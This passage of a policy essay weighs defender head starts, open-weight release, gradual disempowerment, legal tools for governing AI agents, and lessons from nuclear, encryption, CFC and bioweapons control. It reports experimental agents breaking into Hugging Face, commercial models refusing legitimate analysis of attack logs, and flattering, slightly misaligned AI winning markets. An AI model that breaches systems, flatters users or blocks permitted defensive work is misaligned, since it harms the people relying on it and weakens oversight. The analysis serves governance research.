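Giving defenders the model first seems to avoid the dilemma. But defenders gain no protection just by having the model. They have to find the flaws, write the patches and install them before adversaries get a substitute, and also before the public release. If defenders complete this work at rate μ and the private period lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance that they finish in time is

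μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate.

His baseline value for μ is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average. With the adversaries' rate at 0.95 a year and a private period of one year, the first term is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.97. The chance of success is about 0.70. Extending the private period indefinitely would raise it only to 0.72, because adversaries could still find a substitute first. If deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need only three months, a one-year private period succeeds 11% of the time. The laboratory would do better to help defenders install patches than to give them a longer private period.

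*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival game-theoretic model that is more favourable to early access. The laboratory moves first, and its release date determines what an attacker and a defender can do afterwards. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. In this game, the gap between the two sides' capabilities matters most, and making both more capable does little to help the defender.

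The study compared five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners before any public release. When the attacker and defender always had the same model, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, and the defender ended up only slightly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone for 24 weeks brought the frequency back to 0.27. Withholding it from both sides would have given the defender no head start.

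Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's difficulty to the extra steps, but their inputs suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Those inputs imply that, with Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to exploit a flaw and a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. With GPT-4o, the attacker would take 39 weeks and the defender 35. The defender had the extra steps in both cases. The attacker became the faster of the two because the models' estimated skill at writing exploits grew more quickly than their skill at writing and testing patches.

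Those estimates came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not from experiments. Landolt and colleagues asked the model to play five security experts and convert benchmark results into weekly chances of success. When they varied the estimates at random, early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials. The random variation allows for disagreement among the five simulated experts, but not for an error that all five share because they are the same model.

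The game also assumes that the attacker can't get the new model, or an equivalent, during the private period. Commey drops that assumption. With his baseline rates, a 24-week head start has about a 58% chance of producing protection in time. Despite this difference, both analyses support early access for defenders, provided that it is exclusive and defenders act quickly.

### Lasting benefits against a loss that can't be undone

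Neither the speed comparison nor the head start settles whether a laboratory should release its weights. Kapoor and colleagues said that marginal risk is an incomplete guide to release because it doesn't weigh the benefits. They wrote that open weights let people outside the laboratory study the model, adapt it to their own language, run it without sending private data to anyone, and decide for themselves what it should refuse to do. They cautioned that much research also needs the training data, and that open weights do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published argues that American leadership in AI depends on an open ecosystem reaching every sector of the economy.

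Commey counts such benefits per year, then subtracts the yearly harm and a one-time amount for the losses expected because the weights can't be recalled. Immediate release is better than controlled access if its other gains exceed the extra harm from giving sophisticated adversaries the capability sooner. In a simplified version of the model, suppose those other gains are worth a fifth of the harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start instead of never. Adversaries would then need to find substitutes at a rate of 1.4 a year, an average wait of under nine months, for immediate release to be better. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss outweigh the benefits, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

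At his baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beats controlled access by 0.35 on an arbitrary scale. It gains 0.74 from wider benefits and 0.59 from a better balance between defenders and sophisticated adversaries, but loses 0.60 through opportunistic misuse and 0.38 through irreversibility. Halving the assumed benefits or doubling the assumed irreversible loss would make controlled access slightly better. Someone who thinks a published AI model might be one of Bostrom's black balls would put the irreversible loss far higher than 0.38, and nothing in his calculation shows that they would be wrong.

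Controlled access can also cause lasting losses, for example if a government captures the one company that everyone depends on. Commey sets these losses at zero in the baseline, an assumption that favours control. He also warns against leaving the calculation to the laboratory, which may restrict a model to protect its subscription revenue or release it to undercut a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse.

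### A ranking that moves with its inputs

In Commey's baseline, giving defenders access 1.72 years before everyone else does slightly better than immediate release. He advises against drawing conclusions from the length, which is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

He then recalculated the ranking for 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose to search, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights came first in 33.4%. Within the original ranges, the assumed size of the benefits affected controlled access's share more than the adversaries' speed did.

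Commey also assumes in his baseline that everyone can use published weights immediately. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small hospital may be able to download such a model but not run it. When Commey allowed for such delays and kept his other baseline values, immediate release did better than a defender-first period only if defenders started using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

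Better data could narrow these ranges, but Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured. Two are how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute, and how long ordinary defenders take and at what cost. Researchers have measured the time between the release of closed models and comparable open-weight ones, but a particular group may get a substitute earlier or later. The list also includes how quickly access turns into installed protection, how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much extra defence comes from wider participation.

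The sixth is how often the safeguards on hosted models obstruct legitimate defenders. In one known case, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face didn't name the commercial providers, and nobody has counted how often such refusals happen or measured how long they delay a response.

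## Whether a society can govern systems that act on their own

Suleyman's second question, whether AI can be kept under control as it grows more autonomous, would remain even if nobody used AI to do harm. The answer depends on who is trying to control what.

A developer controls its AI system if it can correct or stop the system. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, defines loss of control in its *Q&A* (2026) as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. A state controls developers and operators if it can find them, learn what they are doing and make them obey the law. A society controls the combined effect of many AI systems if its people, through governments, markets and other institutions, can see how that effect is developing and change it.

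A society can lose control of AI even when developers can control their own systems and governments can enforce the law. Suppose that 100,000 companies each let an AI agent manage their cash, most of it uninsured. Every agent follows its owner's instruction to keep the money safe, and every supplier has a licence and obeys the law. One morning a rumour spreads that a sound bank is in trouble. Each agent calculates that the last company to withdraw will lose the most, so they all withdraw within minutes. The bank can't sell its long-term loans that quickly, and it fails. Any developer could have stopped its own agents, and the regulator could have punished anyone who broke a rule, but no one had broken one.

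Governments can regain this kind of control. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite the curbs that followed, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. But a crash is sudden and obvious, and regulators can base a rule on how far prices fall. Slower changes may be harder to notice and may lack a comparable measure.

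### When many agents interact

Tests of one system at a time can miss these failures because they come from how the systems respond to one another. Suppose two booksellers use software to set their prices. One program always sets its price 1% below the rival's, and the other always sets its price 25% above because its owner plans to buy the rival's copy and resell it. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they multiply both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, every round. A £10 book would cost about £700 after twenty rounds.

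Agents built on the same model can also fail together. If 1,000 hospitals use AI to order medicines, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day, an average of ten hospitals will have an error each day. If the errors are independent, the other hospitals can help those ten. But if all the hospitals use one model and the same unusual input causes it to fail, they may go 99 days without an error and then all fail on the hundredth. The average is still ten a day, but when the failure happens, no hospital can help the others.

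Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, writes that using AI in more and more settings might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape, even if no AI system seized power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. On that view, managing the risk falls largely to the people who decide how AI enters the economy, because the developer of any one model sees only a small part of what is happening.

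### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument that societies could lose control slowly. It starts from the fact that institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This gives institutions a reason to treat people tolerably well even when nobody forces them to. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, that reason would weaken, even if no AI system rebelled.

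Their argument makes six main claims:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will. Critics mostly accept this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. The dispute here is over how much the dependence matters.
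3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Critics contest this heavily, since people could still own the machines and cast the votes.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. This is plausible, but regulators could change the rewards.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when highly automated companies use their profits to influence the law. The same links could also help people, if voters who still control the government use it to protect their incomes.
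6. The process could leave humanity permanently without influence, and perhaps extinct. This is the most disputed claim, because it requires even the most powerful people to lose control and fail to get it back.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning each AI system with its owner's intentions would be enough. A company's system might raise profits and a ministry's might meet its targets, as intended, while the public lost influence over both institutions. They discuss an older scenario called the production web, in which automated companies trade mostly with one another. Each company does well by its own measure, but the economy gradually stops producing what people need.

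The argument rests on incentives and historical comparison. Nobody has measured how much of a government's good behaviour comes from needing its citizens, so nobody can say how much that behaviour would worsen if it no longer needed them.

### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, offer the closest real test of how a government behaves when it depends little on its people's work. A general strike would ruin a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing work, so that government has good reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If oil provides 90% of the revenue, the same strike threatens at most a tenth of it, provided the wells keep running. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on revenue from AI would have as little reason to listen to its citizens.

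*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens that AI models process, uses the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend a good deal of oil money on public jobs and services. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that rulers who don't need their subjects' taxes can keep them comfortable while giving them little say. The paper recommends that legislatures pass the tax before governments lose interest in their citizens. But a token tax would make the state more dependent on AI for revenue, so it would help only if citizens also had a secure right to the money.

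Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one, so strong institutions can survive a windfall. That is encouraging for democracies that adopt AI now. But every oil state still needs police, soldiers and officials, and governments have fallen when those people refused orders. AI might do some of their work too, so a state that ran on AI could need its citizens less than any oil state does.

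### Who would still hold power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that they would all lose power. People would still own the companies, machines and land, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. AI might produce most films and books, but people would have the money and decide what to buy.

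The author's main objection is that a few dozen politicians and executives in the United States and China would control the most important systems. If those systems were aligned, meaning that they did what their owners intended, they could warn this group before it lost control, and a group that small could probably agree to prevent the loss. The author therefore guesses that extreme concentration of power in human hands, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to aligned AI.

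Owning something doesn't always mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. People who lived on shares would also depend more completely than workers do now on the state to protect their property. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a shareholder whose labour nobody wants would have no way to earn a living if she lost her shares. English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their example is a poor precedent for a loss that nobody notices.

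The same notes also contain an attempt at the most convincing case for the opposite view, a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt those companies' models for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and avoids awkward truths about the future, so the firms sell that. The share of the economy held by people who refuse to use such systems shrinks. The systems are slightly misaligned, though none seeks power, and competition rewards people for overlooking the misalignment.

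If the author is right that power would end up with a few owners, humanity would not have lost control to machines, but most people would have lost it to the owners. Suleyman asked about control by society, and on that question the author, though optimistic, concedes much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Choosing what to delegate

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep control of AI because they choose what to hand over to it and will have decades to learn how to control it. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate is now two years old, and agents have spread since then, so it is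 weak evidence of current use.

They expect dangerous uses to spread most slowly. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

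An organisation that adopts AI also has many ways to supervise it. It can give a system access only to the files it needs, audit its work, make its actions reversible, or have it refer uncertain cases to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will be this kind of supervision. They also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. Waymo, reportedly the most cautious of the self-driving car companies, became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

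The driverless cars show that customers and regulators punish AI that works badly, but gradual disempowerment could come from AI that works well. A company that replaces its staff with reliable agents will probably gain customers, and there will be no crash to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval often becomes a formality or a less careful competitor wins. Supervision that costs less would face the same pressures, though they would be weaker.

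*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an organisation could lose the ability to choose. Managers come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. Their staff get less practice and lose the skills needed to judge the AI's decisions. Nobody in the organisation can then challenge those decisions effectively, and taking the work back looks reckless. Each step seems reasonable to the people who take it. An organisation could interrupt this process by keeping trained staff on difficult cases.

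The change could begin before agents replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they could win much of the market while still employing people, even if adoption is slow.

### Whether people would resist

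Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory of Kulveit and colleagues leaves out politics. It includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. A society that believed it was losing control might react violently long before it had lost any, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and serious conflict, and thinks a quiet slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

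This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because people need leverage to resist. Strikes work when employers need workers, and mass protest works partly because soldiers may refuse to shoot. If AI weakens that leverage, people will have a much better chance of resisting if they act early than if they wait for clear proof.

### Too early to know, too late to change

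*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British academic David Collingridge, describes a difficulty with acting early that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a society can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have planned around other transport in 1905, but nobody could foresee the traffic and pollution that cars would cause. By 1965, people had built their homes and workplaces around the road.

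Over time, people come to understand AI better, but they also come to depend on it more. This complicates the hope, expressed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that a slow problem will leave time to understand it and respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so in practice, because it has no other way to run its hospital wards or deliver its goods. The paper judges control by whether people could actually reverse a decision to delegate.

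Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee every mistake. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests keeping independent backup systems, maintaining staff expertise, and rehearsing the switch back to human operation. For example, a hospital could run its bookings without agents one day a month to learn how many staff it would need in an emergency. These precautions don't require predicting which harm will occur, but they cost money every month, so competition discourages them unless a regulator or insurer requires them of everyone.

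### Instruments for governing agents

Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, analyzes AI agents using the law that governs people who act for others, such as brokers. A human agent may know more than the client, use wide discretion or be disloyal, and clients usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to establish who is liable for them. Much of this infrastructure doesn't exist yet, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists monitoring of the AI ecosystem, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for agents among its research priorities.

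An identity scheme would give each agent a digital credential that a bank or website could check before dealing with it. A developer that hosts a model can issue and withdraw the credential, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. Once a model's weights are public, the scheme therefore depends on banks, marketplaces and cloud companies refusing agents that lack a credential. An agent might then pose as a person, and services could reliably prevent this only by making human visitors prove who they are, which would take away some of everyone's privacy.

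A credential is of little use to a victim unless it leads to someone who can pay damages. It may also be unclear what counts as one agent, because a single model can run as thousands of copies that share a task and then disappear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving agents a legal identity through companies with human owners, which it calls A-corps. A victim could then sue the company and claim its assets. To the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, the paper replies that people could still vote and regulate AI. That reply holds only if votes and regulation remain effective as AI takes over more of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

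A criminal with a downloaded model won't set up an A-corp. Investigators would have to trace him through payments, network records and the account that rented the computers. A legislature could help by requiring hosting companies to verify their customers or making them liable for unregistered agents on their machines. Neither rule would cover someone with suitable hardware at home, though investigators could still trace him if the agent used a bank or another service that kept records.

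Incident reporting is meant to reveal patterns that no single operator can see, such as the same error in many hospitals. The developer of a hosted model can report failures from its logs. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't see most uses, so reports have to come from operators, hosting companies and victims, who may not know which model was involved. Operators would need protection from some penalties, or they would have a reason to stay silent. Public weights do help investigators, who can run an exact copy of the model and try to reproduce the failure, even if the company that made it has closed.

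The most direct way to control an autonomous system is to impose a legal duty to be able to stop it. A company that hosts a model can cut off every customer, though users who depend on it may suffer. Nobody can cut off every user of a model with copies on thousands of private machines, so the duty would have to fall on each operator and hosting company. Banks and other services would also need a quick way to learn which credentials to reject. An operator who ignored an order to stop a system could keep running it until the authorities found the hardware.

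Controlling hardware might close part of this gap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a ban on keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The ban is meant to stop dangerous training and would require an agreement between states, but it would also affect who can run a large model without monitoring. Kimi K3, with its recommended minimum of 64 chips, would probably need a monitored facility if those chips were comparable to H100s, while a 70-billion-weight model on a single server would not.

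## What earlier attempts to contain a technology achieved

Proposals to cap how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored buildings are modeled on nuclear control, in which inspectors account for uranium and plutonium by the kilogram. Nuclear control is the best-known precedent for governing AI, but governments have also tried to contain encryption, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and biological weapons. The results of these efforts ranged from near-complete success to collapse.

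### Nuclear weapons

American officials began work on nuclear control while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. In March 1946 a board of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the State Department. The board started from the fact that producing atomic energy and producing bombs involve much of the same work. If every country ran its own nuclear industry and only promised not to build bombs, its rivals would have only its word, and their fear that it was secretly breaking that promise would tempt them to cheat first.

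The board agreed unanimously that inspectors alone could not solve this. It cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts. It doubted that good scientists would accept such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fail to recognise methods they had never heard of.

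*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and do the dangerous work itself. Inspectors would not need to work out what a mine was for, because any mine outside the authority's control would be a violation. The board admitted that the plan would end the American monopoly sooner, but expected the monopoly to end anyway.

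In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that added penalties no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one study's conclusion that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. The most thorough plan for nuclear control never took effect, largely because of a dispute over who would give up power first, which better inspection could not have settled.

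After the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the United States and other suppliers exported research reactors and trained foreign scientists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made the exchange explicit. As Gomes describes its core bargain, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology.

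The IAEA's inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190. It should then hold 510. If inspectors find only 501, 9 kilograms are missing. That is more than the 8 kilograms that the Peace Research Center Prague (2024) gives as a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb.

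Countries kept much of the benefit of nuclear technology. About thirty generate nuclear power, and most of those have never built a bomb. The weapons also spread more slowly than many people had feared. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). There are still fewer than ten. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

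That comparison somewhat overstates what the treaty achieved. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes Kennedy's condition, "unless we are successful", so he was describing what might follow from failure. Nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without the NPT. West Germany and Japan could probably have built them but relied on American protection. The treaty has also done more to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries than to disarm them, since the nine still had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

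Countries also used material and designs from civilian programmes to develop nuclear explosives. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the NPT, and it called the explosion peaceful. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In the same period Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. He took home designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and Pakistan used them to make bomb material. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

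Even so, a country needed more than the designs to enrich uranium. Libya bought centrifuge designs and many parts, but it still needed thousands of precisely made centrifuges working together. It gave up in 2003 without a functioning enrichment plant.

Iraq belonged to the NPT while it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only in 1991, after the Gulf War. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that such discoveries depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

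Nuclear controls held as well as they did mainly because bomb material is hard to make and few countries could supply the equipment, but also because the superpowers wanted them to hold. One argument in Hatz's review is that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. That common interest has not preserved the rest of the treaty's bargain. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, and SIPRI's director called the outcome another blow to the bargain.

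### Encryption

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government hoped to let Americans protect their own communications while its intelligence agencies went on reading foreign ones. For much of the decade, companies could easily export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1997 a graduate student in California found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 networked computers. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities.

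US export rules left Americans free to use strong encryption, but foreigners who looked for it could get it too. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version by scanning thousands of printed pages, because the rules covered software but not books. The mathematics was public, foreign programmers could write their own products, and online shops needed secure payments. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

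The controls did delay strong encryption for ordinary users abroad, whose web browsers came with weak keys by default. Widely used software still supported weak keys long afterwards, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many supposedly secure connections to fall back on them. The policy held back casual users more than capable adversaries, which is the risk described in Commey's model when defenders are slower than attackers to find a substitute.

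### CFCs

Governments did much better with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam that damage the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited their production and consumption, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. People kept their refrigerators because other chemicals did the same job. The treaty also allowed exemptions for uses that took longer to convert, such as asthma inhalers. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

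The substitutes for CFCs were essential, but companies brought some of them to market only after regulation had created demand. A few large firms made much of the world's supply of CFCs and could expect to profit from the replacements. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid into a fund for poorer ones, which also had an extra ten years to comply. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

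Cheating on the CFC ban was unusually easy to detect, because CFCs spread through the atmosphere and scientists can measure them without entering factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Many of the substitutes for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

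### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans governments from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspection body, so governments largely police themselves. It permits medical and vaccine research, which has continued with little disruption.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's leading sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. It employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. Western governments learned how large the programme was mostly from defectors.

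Inspectors would have struggled even with full access. A factory can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon in the same tanks, and because germs multiply, weighing the stock reveals little. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The ban may still have discouraged many governments, though some of them may have given up a weapon they didn't much want, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield.

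### What made control hold, and how much of it AI has

Five conditions seem to have helped containment: a scarce physical input, few suppliers, detectable violations, a benefit for those who join, and a safe substitute. The table compares the four technologies with AI before and after someone publishes a model's weights. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Scarce input | Few suppliers | Detectable violations | Benefit for joining | Safe substitute |
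|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, at first | Often, sometimes late | Yes | Partly, allied protection |
| Encryption | No | No | Rarely | Little | No |
| CFCs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Rarely | Little | Partly, other weapons |
| AI at the chip stage | Yes, for now | Yes | Partly | Possible | No |
| AI with published weights | Little | No | Rarely | Hard to withhold | Partly, hosted models |

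Controls on CFCs held best even though CFCs need no rare ingredient, so a scarce input isn't always necessary. A scarce input matters more when people have no safe substitute for the technology. Safe substitutes make control easier, and harmless coolants helped to end the use of CFCs. A second source of the dangerous technology makes control harder, which is how foreign encryption programs helped to end export controls on encryption.

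AI resembles nuclear technology most closely at the chip stage. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the supply chain's value. These countries could refuse to supply a developer that ignored their rules, at least until somebody else built comparable factories.

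But chips are harder to police than plutonium. They emit no radiation, and the Peace Research Center Prague calls a significant quantity of compute a moving target, like the shrinking bomb in Toner's uranium example. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve that number every year, it will take about 3,100 after five years. Inspectors who still used the 100,000-chip threshold would then miss a developer with thirty times as many chips as it needed.

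Inspectors would also struggle to tell what the chips were doing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI lacks the sharp distinction between civil and military programmes that exists in nuclear technology. That distinction was less obvious in 1946, when the American board found civil and military nuclear work largely interchangeable. It became easier to enforce partly because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Reactor fuel is usually less than 5% uranium-235, whereas weapons uranium is about 90%. Nobody has found a comparable measurement for AI, since the same chips can train a model for medicine or for hacking, and often one model does both.

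Publishing a model's weights removes most of the remaining advantages. Each additional nuclear bomb needs several more kilograms of fissile material, whereas a model can be copied without any. Libya had stolen designs and still could not enrich uranium, but someone who steals weights has the finished model.

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) concludes that nuclear-style safeguards are no longer sufficient against terrorists' use of AI. Written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download, the paper argues that companies no longer needed billions of dollars to train such a model. Its conclusion is more convincing for the use of models than for their training. DeepSeek still needed a cluster of about 2,000 advanced chips, which a government could have found, but no inspector could check how people used the model once they had downloaded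 it.

Pan and Cheng instead propose taxing AI products according to how much they could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, and giving developers credits for work that reduces that danger. This would give a company a reason to restrict a dangerous model before release. It would do little about a model people had already downloaded, or about a developer in a country that did not collect the tax.

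### Offering AI in return for safeguards

Suleyman's book, as quoted in a review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty". O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is a more detailed version of this idea. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly by denying non-members chips and cloud computing. An international body would set common standards, and its experts and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced hardware and software.

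O'Keefe suggests that poorer members choose their own benefits, such as subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends a narrower plan in which the United States would help build secure data centres in the Gulf and promote useful AI applications abroad, partly so that fewer countries feel they need frontier computing of their own (CNAS, 2025). Since one of its aims is to preserve the American lead in compute, this plan is closer to a commercial alliance than to the NPT.

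A supplier has to be able to withdraw what it offers. It can cut off a hosted model within minutes. If it has exported chips, it can refuse to send more but can't easily retrieve them, much as Canada could not take back the reactor it had supplied to India. It can never take back model weights it has shared. O'Keefe himself warns that a member might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. Hosted access avoids this problem, but a government may not want its hospitals to depend on a service that a foreign power can switch off.

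The offer also has to be better than what a country can get without joining. If a state can already download a capable model for free, joining gives it only the improvement over that model, plus any computing power it receives. Any developer that publishes the weights of a capable model therefore weakens the bargain, even if unintentionally.

O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify such an agreement at an acceptable cost. He also thinks it would work best if private companies did most frontier development, because governments may be reluctant to restrain their own military projects. These limitations are serious because compliance would matter most in the countries with the most advanced AI.

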